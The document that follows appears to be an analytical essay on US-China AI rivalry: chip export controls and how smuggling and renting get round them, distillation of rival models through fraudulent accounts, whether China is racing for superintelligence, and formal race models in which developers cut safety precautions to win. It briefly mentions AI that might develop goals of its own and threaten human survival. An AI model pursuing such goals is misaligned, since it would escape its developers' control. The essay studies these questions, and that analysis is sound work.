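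The United States and China have kept most of the Busan bargain. In September 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said extending the trade truce to 10 January would give time to explore a bigger deal. He said China was buying the soybeans it had promised but falling short on other farm goods, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026). On 5 November the Commerce Department issued a rule keeping the Affiliates Rule suspended until 10 January. A few days later China did the same with its export controls on 16 American organisations, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026).

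The remote-access rule of 15 November was outside this bargain. Its limit of 12 million equals the computing power of about 750 H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). A cluster like the one DeepSeek used for V3 has about 2.7 times the computing power that the limit allows a company to rent. A data centre can also break the rule by renting out too many of the chips it already owns to Chinese companies. The department added licence requirements for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it saw a high risk that someone would pass them on.

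Beijing said the rule violated the two presidents' understandings, but kept its minerals ban suspended until 27 January. Zhao Minghao of Fudan University told The Straits Times that China was keeping the AI dispute separate from the truce, but could still escalate if Washington took further action on chips.

Both governments have since prepared new restrictions. The 20 per cent tariff that the United States proposed in late November could take effect in February or March 2027 and rise to 40 per cent if talks fail, according to Fakti.bg's *New US Tariffs Threaten Truce with China* (2026). China's robot controls take effect on 29 December, and *Trump-Xi-Gipfel in Miami* (2026), an article on a German investors' website, cites a Reuters report that controls on selected AI and biotechnology products will follow.

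### Distillation

A company can also learn from a rival's AI without buying the chips that produced it. In *distillation*, a developer sends a strong model a very large number of questions and trains its own model to imitate the answers. Companies routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. American companies object when competitors distill their models without permission.

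In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. OpenAI made a similar complaint about DeepSeek to a congressional committee that month. In April the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused organisations based mainly in China of copying American models on an industrial scale.

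The figures come from Anthropic, which competes with the companies it accused. It attributed more than 13 million exchanges to MiniMax but only about 150,000 to DeepSeek, too few to explain most of what DeepSeek's models can do. We therefore can't tell from the accusations how much Chinese progress depends on distillation.

Anthropic argued that the copying strengthened the case for chip controls, because a company still needs many chips to distil a model on this scale. That is true, but distillation also makes chip controls less effective, since it lets a developer with fewer chips reproduce abilities that a rival spent heavily to discover. An American company would have to stop selling its best models to people it could not identify to prevent distillation entirely. A lead in AI is therefore harder to keep than a lead in chipmaking, where a competitor can buy a chip and still not know how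 to make it.

### The reasons officials gave

American officials have defended the chip controls mainly on security grounds. In October 2022 they said China was using advanced computing to modernise its armed forces, including its nuclear weapons. The Bureau of Industry and Security gave a narrower reason for the November 2026 rule, saying it was meant to stop Chinese companies from getting round existing restrictions. China also cites security. It describes its minerals as "dual-use" goods, meaning they have civilian and military uses, and after the November rule it promised to protect its "sovereignty, security, and development interests".

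Officials gave economic reasons for the 2018 tariffs, and later for selling chips to China again. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the Commerce Department, said in January 2026 that controlled H200 sales would strengthen the American technology industry. Trump also mentioned American jobs. The government's share of the revenue, collected through a 25 per cent tariff, is harder to reconcile with a security argument, because the payment does not make a dangerous chip safer.

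US officials gave values the most prominence in justifying the controls between 2019 and 2022. In October 2019 the Commerce Department listed 28 Chinese organisations, including the camera maker Hikvision and the face-recognition company SenseTime, over the repression of Uyghurs in Xinjiang. Officials also mentioned surveillance and human rights abuses when they introduced the 2022 chip rules. The second Trump administration has said far less about either, yet it has kept the best chips from China, so the controls do not seem to depend on concern for human rights. They may still depend on distrust of a one-party state, since officials who trusted the Chinese government would worry less about what its army might do with the chips.

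### What the controls did

The controls clearly made computing power harder for Chinese companies to get. In 2024 DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said the ban on advanced chips was his company's problem and money never had been. He had no obvious reason to overstate the controls' effect. Chinese developers still built strong models, partly with chips they had bought before the rules changed.

Others rented or smuggled what they could not buy. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The Institute for Progress, another Washington think tank, estimated that by the end of 2027 China would get nearly a third of its advanced computing power by renting chips abroad and another 7 per cent through smuggling, The Straits Times reports.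 If those estimates were about right, renting and smuggling would together have supplied almost 40 per cent of China's advanced computing power under the rules in force before November 2026. How much the new rule changes this will depend on whether data centres in places like Malaysia find out who their customers really are.

China's own production has grown, though estimates differ. Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year, but he had an interest in showing that the controls worked. According to later press reports, Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its best chips in 2026. Some of Huawei's earlier chips relied on parts that the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC had made for an intermediary, apparently without knowing they would go to Huawei. Bessent thinks China is "probably many years behind" in AI chips, according to TechRadar's *Trump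 and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

By Kessler's figure, the H200s waiting in Hong Kong are three times the number of AI chips Huawei could make in 2025. By keeping most of them out, Beijing gave up a large amount of computing power to protect its own chipmakers. Beijing had wanted self-reliance in chips long before the controls, and set up its first national chip fund in 2014. But the controls gave Chinese companies a reason to want it too. Before 2022 most of them preferred Nvidia's chips, which performed better than Huawei's. Now a company that depends on Nvidia has to worry that Washington will cut it off.

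American companies face the same worry about minerals. *US-China-Handelsfrieden* (2026), from the same German website, reports that China exported a record 41,892 tonnes of magnets in the first eight months of 2026, but only 9.6 per cent went to the United States, the lowest share in the series. From 1 January 2027 American defence contractors may no longer use Chinese magnets. Mint's *While US-China agreement offers trade relief* (2026) cites a study of the 2018–19 trade war, which found that American firms hit by tariffs took three years on average to find a new Asian supplier. These changes often outlast the dispute that caused them, because a company that has gone to that trouble may not return to its old supplier. So even if the first controls were avoidable, they have made the two countries less dependent on each other and later controls easier to impose.

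### Did China force Washington to loosen its controls?

Between the summer of 2025 and early 2026, Washington lifted its restrictions on chip-design software, allowed sales of the H20 to China, suspended the Affiliates Rule and licensed sales of the H200. By then Chinese companies were making better chips, and China had shown that it could stop American factories by cutting off rare earths. Critics of inevitability argue that the controls are a matter of choice, since Washington eased them when China was no weaker. Defenders of structural explanations answer that China's hold over rare earths left Washington little choice, and that their theory would predict that a state gives way to a rival's power.

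Chinese pressure explains two of the four decisions well, because in each the two governments traded one control for another. Washington lifted the software restrictions weeks after China agreed to release magnets. It suspended the Affiliates Rule "in exchange for" a pause in China's rare-earth restrictions, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026). The role of Chinese pressure in the H20 decision is less clear. Lutnick linked the decision to magnets, and Bessent called the H20 a "negotiating chip", but magnet shipments had already recovered in June, before Washington reversed its decision. Huang had also met Trump a few days before the reversal.

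Washington's decision to allow H200 sales to China fits the structural answer badly. The Busan deal terms that the White House published did not include the chip. If China had used its minerals as leverage to get the H200, it would be odd for Beijing to then leave hundreds of thousands of them in Hong Kong. Perhaps Beijing wanted the right to buy them and later changed its mind. But Washington still refused to sell Blackwell chips, so China's leverage did not get it the chips that would have helped it most. Huang's lobbying and the hope of slowing Huawei down better explain the decision.

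A realist could answer that slowing Huawei down helps preserve American power. That may be right, but the same theory would have supported a ban if officials had thought Huawei was further behind. If the realist is right, the balance of power would explain the officials' goal, but their beliefs about Huawei would determine the policy.

The November 2026 rule is a further problem for the structural answer. Washington tightened its controls even though China still refined most of the world's rare earths and the truce had less than two months left. The rule came shortly after the Republicans lost the midterm elections and the press reported Huang's affair. Both events strengthened the officials and politicians who wanted a harder line. The government was also divided. WilmerHale sees a sign of this in the announcement, which said the Treasury and the National Security Council had helped write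 the rule, a job the Commerce Department would normally do itself. Trump then lobbied Nvidia to bring Huang back as chief executive, and it did.

Washington kept the Affiliates Rule suspended, as it had explicitly agreed in exchange for Chinese concessions, but tightened other export controls on which it had promised nothing in writing. China's control of mineral supplies seems to protect particular bargains, but it doesn't give Beijing a veto over American chip policy.

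It is also unclear whether structural theories cover the kind of power that rare earths give China. Mearsheimer measures potential power mainly by a country's population and wealth. China's advantage in magnets comes from decades of investment in a fairly small industry, and the Netherlands has a similar hold over advanced chipmaking through ASML. Realists can widen their definition to include such bottlenecks. But China already dominated rare earths when Biden introduced the chip rules in October 2022, and it did not use that advantage then. By 2025, the situation had changed because Trump had raised tariffs to extraordinary levels and Xi had decided to retaliate in a new way.

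The ZTE case also counts against the structural answer. In 2018 Trump rescued ZTE, a Chinese technology company, from near-certain collapse after Xi asked him to, years before China restricted rare earths. If Trump had refused, or had made the same bargain over Huawei a year later, the technology dispute might have developed differently.

Leaders' choices explain much less about the part of the policy that has not changed. Since October 2022, two presidents from different parties have kept the most powerful AI chips from China, through a trade war, a truce and several summits. Both the power view and the regime view predict this. Chip policy is therefore evidence of a strong tendency to withhold the best technology, though leaders have a lot of room to decide where to set the limit and what to accept in return for moving it. An H200 scores more than three times the 2022 limit, so these decisions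 can affect how fast China develops AI.

The next few years may make it easier to tell which of these explanations is right. The claim that China's leverage was restraining the United States will look stronger if the United States builds its own supply of magnets and then brings back the Affiliates Rule. It will look weaker if the United States brings back the rule while its factories still depend on Chinese magnets, or leaves the rule suspended long after that dependence ends.

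## Whether China is racing for superintelligence

According to The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, people who shaped American AI policy worried in 2021 and 2022 that anyone might misuse advanced AI, but later worried mainly that China would reach AGI first and gain a lasting advantage. Chip controls slow Chinese AI whatever Beijing wants it for, but the argument that the United States has to hurry assumes that China is also hurrying towards AGI.

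China competes with the United States over AI. AsiaOne's *Xi pitches China as leader of new global AI order* (2026) reports that in July 2026 Xi used the country's main AI conference to promote open-source technology and present China as the leader of a new global AI order. But a country can want to sell AI to the world, or to have models as good as America's, without trying to build superintelligence first and use it to dominate everyone else.

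### The case that the race is a fiction

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor who studies the risks of frontier AI, thinks China is not aiming for superintelligence. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, he writes that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung quote this passage and largely agree with it in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026). In a longer extract quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh argues that a race needs at least two competitors trying to win, and that the companies racing to AGI are mostly American ones racing each other.

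He acknowledges the wider rivalry. In an article for The Wire China, he and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, call AI competition between the two countries "inevitable for now".

Part of his evidence is about who promoted the idea of an AI race with China. *When the Chips Are Down* (2026), a paper he wrote with three co-authors about technology companies as power brokers, traces how the idea spread. One of the co-authors sets out much of the argument in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions in government money to keep pace. One official later concluded this was a sales pitch. In 2021 a national commission led by Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, warned about China's progress and called for a fivefold rise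 in Pentagon spending on AI. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that the survival of the free world was at stake. He then launched a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres and reportedly manages over $1.5 billion.

These people gained from the story, as Snyder's theory of exaggerated threats would predict, but it could still be true. Money is a weaker explanation for why some others spread it. Transformer traces the 2022 chip controls partly to officials such as Jason Matheny, who had earlier studied threats to human survival at Oxford. Someone who feared that AGI was such a threat would have a reason to warn about it even without a financial interest. To show that the story is false, Ó hÉigeartaigh needs evidence from China.

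### China's plans and what it has done

In 2017 the Chinese government set a goal of leading the world in AI by 2030, which first alarmed Washington. Its later plans are mostly about using AI. Under the "AI Plus" initiative of August 2025, ministries and local governments are supposed to spread AI through science, industry, consumer goods, public services and government. The initiative aims for AI devices and agents to reach 70 per cent of their potential users by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030, though the Indian newspaper Amar Ujala notes that the government has not said how it will measure this. The initiative does not mention AGI or superintelligence.

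The five-year plan for 2026 to 2030, published in March 2026, goes a little further and promises to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". Transformer takes the cautious wording to mean that Beijing has not committed itself to any approach. The Chinese term also translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", which is less dramatic than the English term. Still, the country's most important economic plan now mentions AGI, which AI Plus did not do seven months earlier.

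Beijing has pressing economic reasons to prioritise putting AI to use. China's population is shrinking and ageing, and its leaders want robots to take over work as people retire, according to New York Times reporting relayed by the Greek news site Enikos. VandeHei (2026) writes in *Inside China's mind on AI* that Chinese officials want AI they can monitor and steer at every level of the economy. The government's main planning body has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. A country that adopts electricity a year late loses some growth, but it doesn't risk its independence as it might if a rival got a decisive weapon first. If Chinese leaders believe the comparison with electricity, they have much less reason to rush than Aschenbrenner thinks.

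Xi used stronger language in April 2025, when he told the Politburo, the Party's top leadership, that AI was a strategic technology. He urged officials to master advanced chips and basic software and warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges", as *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) recounts. But he could have said all this about a technology he merely considered vital to growth and defence.

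We can learn little about secret military work from public plans, because no government would disclose it there. The plans are a better guide to civilian spending, since ministries, state banks and provinces take their priorities from them.

Beijing's conduct also fits its plans. It has made no concerted effort to pool the country's computing power, which Transformer considers necessary for a serious state project to build AGI. In 2026 it left hundreds of thousands of Nvidia's H200 chips in Hong Kong, which is hard to explain if its leaders thought a few months' lead could decide who rules the world. It also encourages Chinese companies to publish their models' weights, so Americans can run and study them. Rendall and colleagues point out that the nuclear arms race involved much more secrecy and tighter control of technology than we see in AI today. Two of them had already expressed doubt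 that a race was under way in *Against racing to AGI* (2025).

None of this is conclusive. A government that expected a race to last 20 years might refuse American chips to build up its own industry. Publishing models also helps a country that is behind, because it wins users and makes it harder for the leader to charge high prices. China might stop publishing its best models if it took the lead.

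### The case that China is racing

Leaders of Chinese AI companies have stated much larger ambitions than their government has. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in 2024 that his company was aiming for AGI, which might take two, five or ten years but would come within our lifetimes. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, called AGI a certainty and said the ultimate goal was superintelligence that could improve itself.

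In *Trump on superintelligence*, the blogger jacquesthibs (2026) reports similar, newer statements: Zhipu, another Chinese developer, wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist calls AI that improves itself "a very plain idea". His impression is that Chinese companies now take AGI seriously but not yet superintelligence. That distinction may matter less than it seems, because a company that automates its own research just to make a better product could end up building superintelligence without intending to.

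But Chinese executives have the same reasons to exaggerate as American ones, since grand aims attract investors and talented staff. If we discount Altman's warnings because he gained from them, we should also discount Wu's promises. The companies' budgets also fall well short of their ambitions. In February 2025 Alibaba promised to spend about $53 billion on AI and cloud computing over three years. Zhipu has raised around $2 billion in total, while Microsoft alone has put $13 billion into OpenAI.

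The best evidence of government pressure comes from a Wall Street Journal investigation of November 2025, which appeared in the Hindustan Times as *The AI Cold War That Will Redefine Everything*. In early 2024 Chinese companies were so far behind that many relied on free models from the American company Meta. One leading Chinese company said ten government agencies had called it in a single month to demand action on Chinese models. Regulators, who had at one point required each company to prepare as many as 70,000 test questions before releasing a model, simplified the procedure. More than a dozen local governments offered cheap computing power, some of it from restricted American chips obtained through underground channels. In early 2025, a month after DeepSeek released its R1 model, Xi met Liang and other executives and told them to concentrate on AI.

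Officials were racing in the ordinary sense, since they feared falling behind and loosened their own rules to catch up. But this is weak evidence that they wanted superintelligence. They did not want China to depend on American models, and a government could feel that way about any important software.

The Journal also describes a plan to connect hundreds of data centres into a shared pool of computing power by 2028, which some call a "national cloud". The state could use the pool to train one enormous model, but it would be just as useful for AI Plus, since it could lend processors to many users. Distant data centres are also harder to use for a single training run than one large cluster.

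Some Chinese officials do describe AI as a contest between great powers. *La strategia cinese per l'IA* (Miele, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, called it the main battleground of global technological competition and a new arena of strategic rivalry. Mint's *China also thinks AI could kill us* adds that Beijing has no intention of slowing down while Americans debate whether AI will end humanity. So Americans did not invent the whole idea of an AI contest. Ó hÉigeartaigh's claim still holds because it is narrower, and Chen was writing about technological competition in general.

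### State money and military programmes

The Chinese state has spent a great deal on AI and chips. Its national chip fund received $20 billion in 2014, $29.5 billion in 2019 and $47.5 billion in 2024, according to Miele, and the government added an $8.2 billion AI fund in early 2025. Economists estimate that state-guided funds put more than $184 billion into AI companies between 2000 and 2023. In 2025 the government and state banks promised hundreds of billions more, including 1 trillion yuan (about $140 billion) from the Bank of China for AI and robotics.

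These figures do not show how much goes into frontier models. They also cover chip factories, robots, data and applications, and they include promised bank loans that may not have been spent. A government that cared only about putting robots in factories could produce similar totals.

The evidence about military programmes is thinner. China's government wrote in its 2019 defence white paper that "intelligent warfare" was on the horizon, and the technology park that Xi visited near Beijing in February 2026 displays chips for nuclear missiles. The Washington Times (2025) describes a report that mapped 207 Chinese AI data centres and claimed that one of them, an underwater centre off Hainan running DeepSeek-based systems, has military connections. The newspaper used AI to help produce the article, and one of the report's two publishers, the Schmidt-linked Special Competitive Studies Project,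 has long urged Washington to compete harder.

Even if the report is right, armed forces can use AI without anything close to superintelligence, as the US military does. Military use gives each country a good reason to fear the other's progress, but we can't infer from it whether either is trying to build a system that would end the rivalry permanently.

### How far behind China is

Epoch AI, an American research group, estimated in January 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation compared DeepSeek's models with American ones. It found the largest differences in software engineering and computer security, where the best American model solved over 20 per cent more tasks. Both results are old for this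 field, and the second comes from a government that wants to lead in AI.

Other measures make the gap look smaller. In late 2025 Chinese models were at or near the top of almost every category on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the answer they prefer. But a model can write pleasant answers and still fail at a long, difficult job. Developers can also tune a model to do well on public tests. Comparisons of released models may understate America's lead if its companies keep stronger models for internal use.

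Some of China's progress may also come from distillation, which helps a company stay close behind a rival but is less useful for overtaking it. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *AGI Race* reports that Liang said the gap between the two countries looks like one or two years, but the real gap is between creativity and imitation. Because following closely is cheaper than leading, a small gap doesn't show that China is trying to be first.

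The difference in computing power seems much larger. In 2025 Epoch AI found that the United States had about three-quarters of the computing power in the large AI clusters it could identify, and China about 15 per cent. But its data covered only a small part of the world's total, and Chinese companies have good reason to hide restricted chips or rent them abroad. The difference in investment is also large. American AI companies raised $285 billion in private funding in 2025, according to Enikos, over 50 per cent more than China's state-guided funds had invested in 24 years.

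China could afford a bigger effort. In 2024 it spent slightly more than the United States on research and development of all kinds, according to OECD figures that Miele cites. Its leaders might have decided against a race to AGI, but a shortage of chips could also explain the smaller effort, since China can't buy chips that nobody will sell. Liang complained that year that his company lacked chips.

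Whether China is holding back by choice or for lack of chips affects what it would do with more of them. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* gives both constraints on the industry and Beijing's policy as reasons Chinese developers compete in other ways. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that betting everything on scale would make no sense for Chinese laboratories, which have fewer advanced chips and less capital. If those shortages are the main reason, China might start racing once Huawei can make enough good chips, but if Chinese leaders see AI as a new kind of electricity, they would use the extra chips mostly to put more AI in factories and hospitals.

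### How a false belief can become true

As constructivists argue, talk of an arms race can help to start one, even if Chinese leaders do not believe in superintelligence. Suppose Washington began a crash programme because it wrongly thought Beijing had one. Chinese leaders might decide that even a 10 per cent chance of the Americans being right about superintelligence was too high to ignore, and start their own programme.

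Something like this happened with the atomic bomb, when an American project meant to beat Germany helped start a race with the Soviet Union. The United States began the Manhattan Project largely because it feared a German bomb, but by 1942 Germany had decided against a full-scale effort. American investigators learned this in late 1944, and the project continued. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and he warned Stalin that they must be working on a weapon. Soviet spies reported the same. Stalin approved a small programme, then gave it enormous resources after Hiroshima.

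The American and Chinese governments have already reacted to each other on AI. The Wall Street Journal reports that after the United States tightened its chip controls in late 2023, Chinese officials became convinced that AI developers needed more support. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a "snowball effect", in which harsher American measures push China to look for leverage elsewhere, possibly even in the Taiwan Strait. Hindustan Times' *Xi-Trump meeting* gives two earlier examples of China responding to exclusion: its BeiDou navigation satellites, which followed the Taiwan crisis of 1996, and its own space station, which it built after American law kept it out of the international one. In both cases China knew that the technology worked because others already had it, but nobody has built superintelligence, so pursuing it would be a gamble.

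American talk of a race can also weaken the people in China who favour caution. In July 2025 the Trump administration opened its AI Action Plan by stating that the United States was in a race for global dominance. Samm Sacks, an American researcher on Chinese technology policy, was then at a conference in Shanghai, where a Chinese participant said the plan made things very hard for those arguing for safety measures.

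But talk alone does not seem to have been enough so far. When Beijing left the H200s in Hong Kong, it had been hearing Americans call for an AGI race for at least two years. Mixed American policy may also have made the talk less convincing. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction". Rendall and colleagues observe that a government fully committed to a race would not have sold H200s to its rival.

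Progress in AI might do more to change Chinese minds. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke wrote in 2025 that most of China's influential policy advisers did not think AGI was imminent. In November 2026 an article in the Party magazine Qiushi warned that AI might develop goals of its own in an "intelligence explosion" and threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs, Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, considers this the strongest such language yet in a publication this authoritative. The article did not call for a slowdown, and it may not express official policy. If Chinese leaders came to believe the warning, they would have reason to fear both a race and an American victory in it.

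Ó hÉigeartaigh worries about what happens if only some leaders expect superintelligence soon. He asks whether nuclear deterrence would have worked if governments had held very different ideas of what the bomb could do. A government that sees AI as ordinary technology might carry on with a large training project without realising that its rival regards the project as a threat to its existence.

### What would show a change in Beijing's aims

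No single sign would settle whether China is racing for superintelligence, because China might have other reasons to do most of the things we would expect in a race.

| | What China does now | What would suggest a race to superintelligence | Another possible reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans | It sets targets for the use of AI and promises only to "explore" paths to AGI. | It gives AGI a deadline, a budget and a body in charge. | Officials often relabel existing projects to get funding. |
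| Computing power | Many companies and local governments have their own. | The state reserves most of the best chips for one or two developers. | It expects tighter American controls and wants to avoid waste. |
| American chips | It discourages companies from buying them. | It buys all it can, even if Huawei loses sales. | Its own chipmakers have fallen short of their targets. |
| Openness | Companies publish the weights of many leading models. | The state orders them to stop. | It fears misuse by criminals or foreign armies. |
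| Researchers | They work mostly for companies and publish widely. | Many of the best move to state laboratories and stop publishing. | It fears that foreign companies will hire them or steal their work. |

Changes in how China uses its chips would be the strongest evidence of a race, since they would hurt Chinese companies and delay AI Plus. New wording in a plan would be much weaker evidence because China would give up almost nothing by changing it. Some restrictions on researchers already exist. In 2025 Chinese authorities reportedly warned AI leaders against travelling to the United States, where they might give away secrets or be detained. We would expect such a warning in a race, but also in any bitter trade dispute.

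China could try to hide a large project, but while advanced chips are scarce, it would have to take many of them from companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek. Those companies' customers and foreign competitors would probably notice slower services and fewer new models. These signs would become less reliable if Huawei made enough chips to supply both the companies and a secret project.

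## How rivalry changes the payoff from caution

Fear that China is trying to build superintelligence first can change how carefully Americans work, even if China is not trying to. Suppose an AI company wants to spend six months testing a new system. If nobody else is close, the delay is only an inconvenience. If a hostile rival would finish in those six months, the company's government may decide that testing is more dangerous than skipping it. Researchers have built simple mathematical models of this choice. We can use them to work out when caution is the better option and which assumptions that answer depends on, but not to predict what Washington or Beijing will do.

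### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early and influential model in which several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, which is how good it is at building AI, and chooses a level of safety from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's safety is the probability that its AI works as intended, so a winner with a safety of 0.7 has a 30 per cent chance of causing a disaster that ruins everyone.

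Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − e, where e is its *enmity* towards the rival. A team with e = 0 does not mind who wins, while a team with e = 1 thinks a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster.

Now suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by an amount Δ. The follower can win only if its safety is lower than the leader's by more than Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower has two options:

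- It can undercut the leader and win with a safety just below s − Δ, which is also its expected payoff.
- It can let the leader win. The leader's AI works with probability s, and the follower then gets 1 − e, so its expected payoff is s(1 − e).

Undercutting is the better choice if s − Δ is greater than s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > Δ/e. The leader can therefore choose a safety level of at most Δ/e, capped at 1, without being undercut. Armstrong and colleagues reach the same limit.

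If Δ is 0.2 and e is 1, the leader's safety can be no higher than 0.2, which leaves an 80 per cent chance of disaster. At e = 0.5 it can be 0.4, and at e = 0.2 the leader can take every precaution. If the leader chose a safety of 0.5 when e = 0.5, the follower could win with a safety of just under 0.3, which is better than the expected payoff of 0.25 from losing. If the leader chose 0.3, the follower could win only with a safety below 0.1, so it would rather lose, with an expected payoff of 0.15.

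The leader still wins in this model, but the threat of being overtaken forces it to cut its precautions. How far it has to cut them depends on the follower's enmity and not on its own. (Armstrong and colleagues do not draw this distinction because they give every team the same enmity.) If the United States is ahead, its room for caution depends on how much Chinese leaders fear an American victory. This supports Colby and Kaplan's advice not to threaten the Communist Party's rule. If a promise to leave the Party alone cut China's enmity from 1 to 0.5, the United States could double its safety. But Chinese leaders would have to believe the promise, and Friedberg doubts they would.

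These results depend on the assumption that every safety measure slows development. Rendall and colleagues think this is usually true. They expect a race to leave less time for safety research, draw money and people away from it, and make it harder for the two countries to work on it together. Some precautions also help a country compete, though. Guarding a model's weights slows researchers down, but it stops a rival from copying the model, so a government in a race has good reason to do it.

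There is some evidence that followers behave as the model predicts. Chinese regulators simplified their tests for new AI models in 2024, when Chinese companies were far behind. But those tests checked what chatbots would say, so simplifying them is weak evidence that China would accept a higher risk of losing control of AI.

### Why knowing more can make a race more dangerous

Armstrong and colleagues also asked what happens if teams know less about each other. They assumed that each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and some maximum. The table uses their formulas with a maximum of 2, so capability can change a team's score twice as much as dropping every precaution can.

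| Chance of disaster | Two teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody knows any team's capability | 0% | 0% | 60% |
| Each team knows only its own | 33% | 19% | 67% |
| Everyone knows every team's | 42% | 23% | 67% |

A team that doesn't know how capable it or its rivals are has little reason to skip precautions. Skipping a few probably won't decide the race, and it will make the team's AI more dangerous if the team was going to win anyway. A team that knows the race is very close also knows that skipping a few precautions would be enough to win. Information can also make a leader more cautious, by showing that it is far enough ahead to take every precaution. With two teams that each consider losing as bad as an AI disaster (e = 1), this happens a quarter of the time. But close races are so dangerous that the information still raises the average risk.

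In this model, disaster is always least likely when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Knowing every team's capability can be safer than knowing only one's own, but only if enmity is low and cutting corners gains a lot of speed. For example, if enmity and the maximum capability are both 0.5, the chance of disaster with two teams is 67 per cent when both know both capabilities and 78 per cent when each knows only its own.

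Despite this result, better measurements of Chinese AI could still calm American fears, as satellite photographs did with the missile gap. In the model, a team that lacks information still judges the odds correctly, whereas the Americans who believed in the missile gap did not. Accurate measurements are likely to help if a government has exaggerated its rival's progress, but to make things worse if they show that the rival is closer than it thought.

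The risk is also much higher with five teams than with two, even if they are no more hostile to each other. The race between China and the United States involves several companies in each country, so peace between the two governments would not end all the pressure to cut corners. But American companies presumably fear each other's success less than China's, and their government can regulate all of them at once.

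### Relative gains and the rivalry coefficient

In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) model rivalry as a concern for relative gains. A country's security equals its own AI capability minus its rival's capability multiplied by ψ (psi), the rivalry coefficient. When ψ is 0, the rival's capability has no effect on the country's security, and when ψ is 1, a gain by the rival reduces that security as much as an equal loss of the country's own capability. They assume that work on alignment, which means making AI pursue the goals its developers intend, slows progress, and they conclude that both countries will do as little of it as they can.

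Catalini and colleagues call this a *prisoner's dilemma*, a game in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. Countries cut safety in this formula because safety slows them down and the formula leaves out the harm from an AI disaster. ψ does not explain why they race. If a careful country reaches a capability of 8 and a reckless one reaches 10, recklessness adds 2 to a country's security whether ψ is 0 or 5.

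The formula does not always produce a prisoner's dilemma either. Each country has a security of 10 − 10ψ if both are reckless and 8 − 8ψ if both are careful, so both gain from shared caution only if ψ is greater than 1. At ψ = 0.5, they get 5 from recklessness and 4 from caution, so by this measure both are better off racing. Catalini and colleagues discuss the danger of misaligned AI, which would give the countries another reason to regret a race, but they would need to add it to the formula to show how much difference it makes.

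The rivalry coefficient, ψ, is more useful for explaining decisions that change what a rival can do. If a chip sale would add 1 to American capability and 3 to China's, it would change American security by 1 − 3ψ, so the United States should refuse the sale if ψ is more than one third. Concern for relative gains can therefore explain chip controls even if it does not explain carelessness. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, enmity affects safety because a team that is too careful can lose to its rival.

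### Whether it matters where the hostility comes from

Fear of a rival's power and dislike of its ideology both enter these models through e or ψ, so the danger of a race depends on how strong the hostility is, whatever its cause. A leader that is ahead by 0.2 and faces a rival with an enmity of 0.8 can set its safety as high as 0.25, whether fear or ideology made the rival hostile.

The cause of the hostility still matters to anyone who wants to reduce it. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust between nations, sharing discoveries and merging projects. These steps could work well if the hostility comes from past choices. They would do less if it comes from China's power, because a friendlier China would be just as powerful. If it comes from the Communist Party's fear of losing control of China, sharing technology might help less than a believable promise not to interfere in Chinese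 politics.

The cause of the rivalry also affects who should want the United States to win. *Against racing to AGI* distinguishes the claim that racing serves a country's interests from the claim that racing is morally right. The second claim requires that the country's victory be much better for the world. The view that democracies would use powerful AI more responsibly supports that claim, but fear of Chinese power does not, since a Brazilian has no obvious reason to care whether the United States or China is more secure.

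High enmity also requires that losing be very bad. *Against racing to AGI* points out that losing would be much less frightening if AI did not give the winner a decisive advantage. Countries want to grow faster than their rivals, but there is no "GDP race", because economic growth has no finishing line. If AI turns out to resemble electricity, as Chinese planners have suggested, enmity should therefore be low.

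### When both sides would rather hold back

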